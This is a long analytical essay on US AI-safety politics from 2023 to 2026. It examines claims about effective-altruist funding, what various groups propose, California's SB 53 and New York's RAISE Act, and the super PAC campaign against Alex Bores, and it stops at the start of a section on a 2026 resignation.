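Most of the figures in this argument come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In *2023*, a review of the year for Techdirt, she reported that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She used the organizations' websites and public donation databases, and left out money for more immediate problems such as jobs, privacy and disinformation. Most of the half billion came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

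A year later, Weiss-Blatt's total in Techdirt's *2024* was $1.6 billion. Much of the increase came from money she had previously left out. In a post on X, reproduced on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had both omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Adding it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she shortened to "over $1 Billion". She also raised her figure for Open Philanthropy from $735 million to about $780 million, which seems to account for the remaining increase to $1.6 billion.

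Open Philanthropy and the institute therefore make up about nine-tenths of the total. The institute's $665 million is the amount it received from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, and Weiss-Blatt doesn't say how much of it remained unspent. Open Philanthropy's $780 million combines three of its grant categories, two of them named for "global catastrophic risks", which usually also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt considers these categories different names for the same thing. She may be mostly right, but Loi and his colleagues at AlgorithmWatch put the foundation's grants for AI safety research at $336 million, less than half her figure.

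These are still large sums for a small field, but they aren't a lobbying budget. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, complained in 2025 that donors worried about AI spent too much on research and too little on persuading legislators.

Weiss-Blatt also counted "hundreds of organizations" in what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that her map includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. A blog and a lobbying group can each count as one organization, so one can infer little from the total about how many of them want any particular law.

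Her evidence about what specific groups wanted is stronger. She quoted the Center for AI Policy's goal to "establish a strict licensing regime, clamp down on open-source models" and make developers liable under civil and criminal law. She also cited *A Narrow Path*, a plan for governments, which says its first phase "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". Weiss-Blatt linked the plan to Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI. The plan does propose a ban, but only on superintelligence. Weiss-Blatt (2026) shortened it to "stopping AI for 20 years" in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, which makes it sound like a ban on all AI.

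In the rest of her list, she likewise writes that several groups "sought to ban currently existing AI models", though only some of them proposed something like that. The Campaign for AI Safety proposed prohibiting the development of any model above the level of GPT-3. The Center for AI Safety, she says, proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which matches what Ball wrote during the fight over SB 1047. But her first example, a Future of Life Institute proposal, called for "stringent regulation" of models above 10²⁵ operations, not a ban. Another group wanted to prohibit developers from publishing such models for anyone to download, but would still have let them sell access. Her list also includes Gladstone AI's "Action Plan", which raised the possibility of jail for people who release dangerous models. As she notes, the US government paid for the plan under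 a $250,000 contract.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In a November 2025 post on X, Sacks pointed to Weiss-Blatt's research and called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg, Sacks argued that it had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He said Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

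Andreessen had accused safety researchers of being "paid to be doomers", whereas Sacks accused donors of paying to turn the public into doomers. Weiss-Blatt's figures can't establish Sacks's claim because she counted money for studying or reducing existential risk, much of which funds technical research that few people outside the field read.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. A foundation under attack would say this whatever its plans were, so the polling is a better test of Sacks's claim.

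The poll figures measure a gap between two countries at one time. They don't show that American opinion soured as the donors spent more, or that Americans trust AI less than people in similar countries where the donors spent little. China also differs from the United States in many other ways that could produce a gap. For example, its government controls the press, its economy grew for a generation as new technology arrived, and Chinese respondents may be more reluctant to criticize something their government promotes.

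Americans' worries also don't fit the theory very well. A college student who writes about effective altruism told Roytburg that people mostly fear "immediate harms" such as cheating, bias and job loss, not the existential risk that billionaires talk about. The student supports the movement and didn't cite a poll. But in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made a similar point about present social and economic problems, though he added that people who feel those problems may also believe in Skynet. Weiss-Blatt's original tally excluded grants for work on jobs, fairness and privacy. If people worry most about those issues, the money she counted went toward promoting a different fear.

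Sacks was right that donors had tried to influence what the public hears. Techdirt reported that Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a popular YouTube channel, and $4.3 million to another, Rational Animations. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* described the Tarbell fellowship, which pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute help fund the fellowship, and readers of those outlets have good reason to want that disclosed.

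The YouTube grants, however, come to less than 1 percent of $1.6 billion. Donors spent far more on trying to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over a decade they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that paying social-media creators was a change of strategy. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined. It got far more views by paying established creators, with 1.6 million for one collaboration and 1.8 million for a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, still complained of a "massive awareness gap with the public", which suggests that the public had not already absorbed the message.

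Weiss-Blatt has herself described a simpler cause of frightening AI coverage. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls a Guardian journalist's remark that "AI worst case scenarios" had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. Other journalists told her that people naturally pay more attention to threats. Newspapers therefore had a reason to print such stories even without foundation funding.

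### Regulation as the halt that doomers could get

A little over nine months before Sacks's post, Ben Landau-Taylor argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay for Palladium Magazine, that regulation and a forced halt were two versions of the same plan. He wrote that doomers want either to slow AI research through "onerous regulations" on AI companies or to halt it by force, and he claimed that most of them see a halt as "desirable but impractical to achieve". If so, anyone in the coalition who proposes a safety bill probably wants a ban but is asking for less because a ban seems impractical.

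He named several groups, including Pause AI, Palisade Research, the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But he gave no evidence of how many of their members would like a halt, and the last two are poor examples. Green-Lowe, who wanted much stronger laws, described them as specialists in moderate bills, such as those funding voluntary safety standards and a public computing facility for researchers. A group trying to stop those researchers' work would have little reason to offer them free computing.

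Landau-Taylor also described disagreements that weaken his own account of a single movement. The coalition, he wrote, "does not have a developed policy platform which they agree on". Some members want laws requiring models to pass safety benchmarks, while others denounce such laws as "safetywashing" that makes dangerous technology look respectable. Some want the United States to keep its lead over China, and others want a treaty with China. He thought they mostly agreed only on slowing AI down somehow. That aim is much vaguer than a ban, and a testing requirement might serve it by slowing AI down a few weeks.

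His main complaint was that the strategy would backfire. He wrote that warnings about superintelligence had already inspired people to found OpenAI and other AI companies, and that if doomers now convinced the US government that AI was that powerful, the government would develop it for the military instead of using regulation to stop it. On this view, safety bills would fail to stop AI even if all their supporters wanted them to.

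Landau-Taylor also said that groups funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) were increasingly involved in writing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) looked at two groups active in three Republican states, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director had also worked there.

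In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January 2026 and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. A Republican introduced their preferred bill on 15 January. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a similar bill days later. In Tennessee, the groups registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a bill, and they ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety. All three bills would require AI companies to publish safety plans.

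The dates and the shared law firm are convincing evidence that the two groups worked with each other and with the bills' authors. That isn't unusual in a state legislature, though Nebraska voters might still want to know about it. But the Examiner complained that the groups had ties to the Left, not that either wanted to stop AI. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire who isn't one of the major donors in Weiss-Blatt's account.

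Encode told the Examiner that it was nonpartisan and supported innovation. The Secure AI Project said that so many officials had probably approached it because the public overwhelmingly favored guardrails. The project doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them also fund a ban campaign.

### Shared donors and staff

Some donors do support both safety-bill groups and ban campaigns. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute. His Survival and Flourishing Fund has given money to Encode and to the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which both sponsored SB 1047. It also funds PauseAI, which wants a global treaty against building AI that matches or surpasses people. The Future of Life Institute also gave Encode a grant.

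Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map, is a weaker example. Techdirt reported that it supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. It had also made grants to MIRI, years before MIRI began campaigning for a halt. But as Landau-Taylor noted, it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a board seat in return. It has since funded safety research at AI companies. If a grant showed that a donor shared the recipient's aims, the OpenAI grant would mean that Open Philanthropy wanted to build advanced AI.

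The groups with the strongest demands often had trouble raising money. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that the Center for AI Policy couldn't get funding from its traditional donors and would close within 30 days without it, and the center did close. Stop AI, a small Bay Area group, wanted life in prison for anyone who broke its proposed limit on training. It had no rich backers, and Weiss-Blatt contrasted its volunteers with the well-funded organizations on her map.

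Donations may become much larger. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimated that employees of the big AI companies could have well over $100 billion for philanthropy once those companies go public. It reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had just asked the White House to slow their own companies down. If many of these employees use the wealth they gained from building AI to fund both ban campaigns and groups that support safety bills, the argument that the two share donors will be much stronger than it was in 2025.

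The groups share staff too. Tristan Williams worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture, and at the Center for AI Safety before joining the Center for AI Policy. Techdirt linked Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research to both the Center for AI Policy and the Center for Humane Technology. Green-Lowe said he had been an effective altruist for 15 years, but he also hired people with ordinary Washington careers, including former aides to one Republican and one Democratic member of Congress and a former adviser to John McCain's presidential campaign.

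People with these ties have held influential positions. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes at length a Politico article from that year, which reported that Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Matheny, a prominent effective altruist, had overseen technology policy in the Biden White House. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a copy of another Politico report, an anonymous researcher complained that constant repetition was pushing lawmakers to focus on existential risk.

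That complaint about legislators' worries may well be fair, but it doesn't show that legislators were moving toward a ban, because people in the same network also work with AI companies. Matheny briefly served as a trustee of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

### Which groups wanted what

What the organizations asked for is better evidence of their aims than who paid them.

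| Organization | Safety bills and similar rules | Pause, halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Proposed strict regulation of the largest models | Published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Center for AI Policy | Endorsed about a dozen milder bills and wrote its own licensing bill | Didn't ask for a pause, but wanted the government to be able to order one |
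| Center for AI Safety | Co-sponsored SB 1047 through its lobbying arm | No general halt, though critics say it proposed banning large open-source models |
| Encode | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and backed state bills on safety plans | None reported |
| Secure AI Project | Backed state bills on safety plans | None reported |
| ControlAI | Not its main demand | Campaigns for a treaty to ban superintelligence |
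| MIRI | Not its main demand | Drafted an international agreement to halt development |

The Future of Life Institute is the clearest case of an organization that supports both AI regulation and a ban. In March 2025, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre went further than the pause letter. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argued that humanity should not build superintelligence or AI with broadly human-level abilities, and should develop other kinds of AI instead. Opponents who say that some supporters of AI regulation also want a ban can correctly cite the institute as an example.

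ControlAI is just as open about its aims. Miotti (2026) is titled *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Groups that publicly call for a ban don't need a reporting bill to disguise that goal.

But Weiss-Blatt suspects that other groups disguise it. She writes in Freethink that doomers have learned to replace talk of extinction with talk of national security and "catastrophic dual-use", so that old proposals can come back "under a new banner". She also says that doomsayers want to pause or stop AI "by any means necessary", and she lists developer liability among the means, alongside a ban on private commercial AI. Some groups surely choose words that legislators will like. But her theory makes the accusation almost impossible to answer, because a sponsor who talks about bioweapons instead of extinction can still be called a doomer in disguise. The text of a bill is a better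 guide to its purpose than the words its sponsor uses to promote it.

### The first-step argument

The best evidence that a milder law could be a step toward a halt comes from the Center for AI Policy, whose leaders said so. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its founding announcement, described the group's focus as a "stop button for AI" within the US government. It said that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development "for multiple years", and that they would need to know where the computing power was and be ready to shut projects down.

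By 2025 the Center for AI Policy had a more modest proposal. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) would have required permits based on independent private audits, but only for developers that spent at least $1 billion on training. Companies would have had to report selling 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centers would have had to know who their customers were. The government would also have gained emergency powers over an AI that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

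"We're not advocating for a pause on AI development," Green-Lowe wrote, but he said the government should be able to impose one. He thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits if anyone could enact and enforce it. But when his staff raised the idea with congressional aides, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing audits got them invited back. He recommended his bill to people who wanted a moratorium because it would provide the data and experts that a moratorium needed.

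At least one reader took the center's first model bill in the same spirit. In the comments on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a LessWrong post, a supporter of restrictions wrote that the whole point was to make fast technological progress "reliably and generally halt", and compared it to the way drug regulators kill most new drugs. (A commenter can't speak for the center, but opponents of the bill would have agreed with every word.)

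Green-Lowe also wrote that three congressional offices had accepted his group's edits to their draft legislation. The edits were of the kind that would give a safety office more power or keep its officials financially independent. He wouldn't name the offices, and none of the bills passed, but a suspicious senator who learned of the edits would have had good reason to read the next AI bill carefully.

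Still, the center's own licensing bill would have created much of what a halt requires. A law that makes companies publish safety plans creates very little of it. Nebraska officials could read every plan without learning where the chips were, and the plans would give them no power to turn off a data center. SB 1047 came closer because it would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and allowed a court to order them to stop. So the first-step argument is strong against the center's bill, weaker against SB 1047, and very weak against the bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee.

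Legislators would also have to vote for every further step. Green-Lowe said Congress wouldn't even discuss a ban, and it's hard to see why a law about audits or safety plans would change that by itself. He thought a disaster might. Congress could then vote for a halt whether or not it had ever passed a reporting law, though the halt would be easier to enforce if there were already a list of the data centers.

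## Reporting laws and the campaign against Alex Bores, 2025 to June 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws mainly require companies to disclose information, so they are much harder to mistake for bans than SB 1047 was. But when Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, a political group with more than $100 million made him its first target, and one of its leaders linked him to "doomers".

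### What the two laws require

SB 53 applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and take in more than $500 million a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties.

Each large company must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the framework's contents, including the standards the company follows, independent assessments, incident response plans, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a new or modified model, a developer must also publish a report on what the model can do, what it is for, and the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessment. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*,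 large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law firm ZwillGen describes reportable incidents as model behavior that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. According to a late staff analysis from the California Legislature, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, so a near miss in those categories does not have to be reported. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

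Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law, SB 53, but this understates the difference. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, its mandatory annual audit, and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It requires companies to explain how they manage risk but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

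The RAISE Act became milder in stages. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir before he entered the New York Assembly. According to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), he wrote a first draft in August 2024, while California was still fighting over SB 1047, and sent it to "all of the major developers" for comment. In December he asked for comments on a second draft. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reported that this openness dismayed some of his allies, one of whom told him, "Brother, these are not your friends." During this process he dropped some of the requirements the industry disliked most, such as audits by outside firms.

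The bill that passed by huge margins in June 2025 still required major AI companies to run safety checks and publish the results. Bores aimed it at disasters that kill more than a hundred people or do a billion dollars in damage.

Hochul then wanted to weaken it further. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described a near stalemate in which she treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators wouldn't accept it. They won back a faster deadline, which requires a company in New York to report a critical incident within 72 hours, even if it only has good reason to believe one has occurred. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, and would have required reports only for incidents that had definitely happened.

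She signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June bill had defined large developers by how much computing they paid for, and the final law uses California's $500 million revenue threshold instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

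Neither law lets an official decide whether a company may build or release a model. Someone who worries about gradual tightening, as Sriram Krishnan did over SB 1047, would probably focus on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which Pozza and colleagues note can write further rules. Watching it is reasonable, but the office can't turn a reporting law into a halt on AI development on its own.

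### Leading the Future picks a target

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Several of its backers had taken part in earlier fights over AI regulation, including Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder whose podcast had presented e/acc as a counterforce to doomers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the AI company Perplexity also contributed.

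Josh Vlasto, one of the two people in charge of Leading the Future, had been chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He was also the spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and frighten other politicians who might regulate crypto. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* described Leading the Future as an attempt to repeat that success. The group says it wants one national set of AI rules and opposes separate state laws.

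In September 2025 Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement from a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, and Bores joined the primary to replace him. Writing in The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled being told in a call on 16 November that an AI super PAC had made him its top enemy and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the group said it would spend at least $10 million.

Leading the Future announced its choice the next day. Its leaders said that Bores had pushed political legislation that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, Newsio reported. They also called the RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state laws that would help China win the AI race. They objected to the law's likely effects and to states regulating AI, and they questioned Bores's motives, but nobody in the group said that he wanted to stop AI.

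Bores didn't expect the group's advertisements to mention AI, because polls showed that voters wanted it regulated, but the first, a 42-second ad released in December, attacked the RAISE Act by name. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* noted that it focused heavily on Bores's wish to regulate AI at the state level. The Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025) quoted its slogan, "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress." A supporter later wrote in *Consider supporting Alex Bores* that the attack ads didn't mention his support for AI safety, which was true of only some of them.

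The second ad, six weeks later, turned to a different subject, Bores's work at Palantir. He had worked there from 2014 to 2019, and the company had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. ICE raids were leading the news in January 2026, and a link to the agency could be especially damaging to a Manhattan Democrat. Bores said he had never worked on the contract and had left the company over it, and his lawyers demanded that the group stop making false statements. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) noted that the controversy began well before he left.

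Leading the Future was also attacking Bores for working at a company co-founded by one of its own backers, Lonsdale. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, while its Democratic arm, Think Big, was paying for the ads. That may be correct, but it does little to address the inconsistency.

The group spent far more on the second message. It spent nearly $120,000 airing the first ad and an initial $326,000 on the second. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) put spending on a Palantir ad at $1 million by 12 February.

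In March Think Big mailed voters a leaflet about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, a CoinDesk article reprinted by BitcoinEthereumNews, said state filings confirmed the leaflet's central claim that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried's political network. Bores was one of only two state-level candidates in New York to get such help, though Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had also supported 196 members of Congress.

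### What reporters heard and what voters saw

Vlasto used the word "doomer" when he talked to reporters. The ads and mailers that the press described used other words.

| When | To reporters | To voters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2025 | "ideological and politically motivated legislation" | The RAISE Act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would CRUSH innovation" | Newsio; *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* |
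| January 2026 | Bores pushes laws "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters" | "He made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE" | City & State; *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* |
| March 2026 | "he is part of this 'doomer' ecosystem" | "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress" | *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*; BitcoinEthereumNews |

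The two messages in the first row nearly match. Both are objections to states making their own rules for AI, but the statement also includes an accusation about motive.

In January, the "doomer" label had almost nothing to do with the advertising against Bores. Vlasto made his remark about doomers in a statement defending the Palantir ad, which accused Bores of profiting from deportations and didn't mention his views on AI risk. Vlasto said openly that the deportation issue would be "potent" in a Democratic primary and that the group would run whatever campaign was most effective. He evidently didn't think the "doomer" label would be effective.

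The March messages are more similar than they look. Critics of effective altruism often bring up Bankman-Fried, who was one of its largest donors before his conviction for fraud. The December ad had already linked the two. It showed a New York Times report that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted, cut to Bankman-Fried in prison, and asked whether the two men were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids". "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto said. Reporters who follow AI policy would connect effective altruism with fear of extinction, while a voter who had never heard of it would just see Bores alongside a man convicted of fraud.

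The Bores campaign claimed that the group had mailed material to voters who had never come across the word "doomer" and "would not like it if they had". *Consider supporting Alex Bores* reprints that passage but doesn't include any mailer containing the word. Campaigns exaggerate, and this one was clearly being playful, so the claim is weak evidence that voters saw the word in print.

In January, Vlasto described Bores as a politician who wanted to please doomers, but by March he was describing Bores as part of their "ecosystem". Vlasto also said the first ad was meant to make Bores look like an "outlier".

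Bores did have backers who worried about AI catastrophe. In the last quarter of 2025 he took about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism. In the comments on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, one supporter praised the "great EA-minded staff around him". But he raised another $364,000 from employees of the major AI labs, who would be unlikely supporters of a campaign against building AI. And *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, which told readers to give him as much as the law allows, puts the chance of extinction from losing control of AI at about one in fifty, just enough to count as "AGI-wary" on the scale that Rob Bensinger proposed in 2023.

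Bores's proposals suggest that he wants to regulate AI rather than ban it. He told NOTUS that concerns about AI were "not a call to throw the baby out with the bathwater". Axios reported that his February plan for federal law included independent safety tests for powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and work with allies on common standards. He also wanted to tax large AI companies to pay for an "AI dividend". The independent tests would go further than the RAISE Act, so an opponent could fairly say he wanted more regulation than his first law contained.

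The group made its harshest claim about motive early in 2026, when its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that "groups who want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence" would endanger the economy and children. Supporters of disclosure laws don't necessarily want to help China, even if slower American development might well do so. Hunt was attributing a bad motive to them, as Brian Chau had done to supporters of SB 1047.

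### Whether the word changed with the bills

The dispute over California's SB 53 followed a similar pattern. David Sacks attacked Anthropic about two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, then attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November. He didn't claim either time that Wiener wanted AI stopped.

These examples are too few to show whether opponents used the word less often than they had against SB 1047, but they suggest that people used it slightly differently. Chau had cited the sponsors' beliefs as evidence of what the 2024 bill was designed to do. Vlasto used "doomer" for the people he said Bores was trying to please, and argued against the law itself on other grounds, mainly that Albany shouldn't be in charge.

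One explanation is that a law about publishing safety plans contains very little that an opponent could call a ban. But by then Vlasto was also campaigning against a candidate, and people who do that talk about the candidate's friends and donors whatever the bill contains.

By May he was making a different accusation. The Verge Today quoted him as saying that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and the "Effective Altruist community". Like Sacks's attack on Anthropic, this grouped Bores with the people Andreessen called bootleggers rather than with people who want AI stopped.

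Bores's Democratic rivals made a similar complaint. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* reported that in a June debate Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, called Bores "in the pocket of big tech". Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, said he could regulate AI better because no big AI company was backing him. Voters who followed the race were therefore more likely to hear that Bores was too close to the AI industry than that he wanted to shut it down.

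### The result and the money

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, the Associated Press had him ahead of Bores by 39 percent to 35 (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). The city's unofficial count, with 94 percent of scanners reporting, gave Lasher 39.04 percent and Bores 35.01 percent (PoliticsNY, *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Schlossberg came third with about 11 percent.

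Federal filings support the usual figure of $8 million for the campaign against Bores. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which Vlasto signed on 10 June, shows $6.47 million spent against him that year. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), part of a tracker built on federal filings, puts the final total at $8.16 million.

The money supporting Bores came mainly from Public First, a rival network that former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up in November 2025. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Days later, an affiliated super PAC ran an ad saying that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat because Bores had stood up to them. Both sides seem to have thought that talking about rich, unpopular people would work better with Manhattan Democrats than talking about catastrophic risk.

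*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total spent in support of Bores at $19 million, which is harder to confirm. Just before the vote, NOTUS put Public First's share at roughly $12 million. The network's Jobs and Democracy PAC, which paid for most of the late advertising, had spent $18.49 million on all its races by December 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), so it can't have spent $19 million on Bores alone. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists two other groups that supported him, but shows them spending only $370,000 combined in the final week. The $19 million could still be right if other groups spent heavily earlier. On either figure, outside groups spent more to elect Bores than to beat him.

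Lasher also had substantial help, though not from AI companies. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him, and Nadler and Hochul endorsed him.

From Leading the Future's point of view, Lasher, the winner, was little better than Bores. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). People back such moratoriums for many reasons, including electricity bills and water, so this doesn't make him a ban advocate. Still, a moratorium would restrict the industry's growth more directly than anything in the RAISE Act. Lasher and Bores, who had both sponsored that law, together won about 74 percent of the vote. On election night, Lasher told the big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

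### What people made of it

Nathan Calvin, who had lobbied for SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode AI, thought the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. He noticed that the group didn't celebrate Bores's loss. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

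The attention surely helped make Bores famous. But he was little known seven months before the vote, and good candidates tend to gain support from that position. Public First also spent millions during those months on ads supporting him, and the effect of those ads can't be separated from that of the backlash. Calvin works for a group that wants politicians to believe that opposing the super PAC is safe, so he had a reason to prefer his explanation.

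Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had mocked SB 1047 as speculative fiction. He thought both sides had failed, because Leading the Future didn't keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat and Public First couldn't claim to have elected a champion of regulation. He told Rogelberg he doubted AI was a top priority for voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

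Before the vote, Carson told NOTUS that even a very narrow loss would prove there was political support for regulating AI. He also said people shouldn't read too much into the result.

It's hard to learn anything about the word "doomer" from this election. Most voters probably never heard it applied to Bores, and someone with no opinion about extinction could have voted against him because of Palantir or because they liked Nadler's choice. The two leading candidates also had the same position on the law that started the fight, so the election wasn't a vote on that law.

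The super PAC may have cared more about other politicians than about these voters. Adam Billen, also of Encode AI, said that its goal was to "scare other legislators into submission", and Kovacevich agreed that both networks were partly sending signals. If so, a four-point loss could intimidate legislators as much as a landslide. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* expected politicians to draw very different lessons from a one-point loss and a one-point win, even though the evidence about the ads would be nearly the same.

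Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in a group of about 20 state lawmakers who work on technology, called the attacks "terrifying" in March. She said "we're all pretty nervous", but that the pressure had made the group more willing to help one another. She was worried about the money and the ads, and didn't mention being called a doomer. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, attacked AI super PAC money throughout his state Senate campaign. He won on the same day Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI.

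## A resignation, a presidential attack and a partial turn, September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a thread on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that people in the industry sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a week, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", the heads of three AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump called the fear a hoax.

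### Why this warning spread

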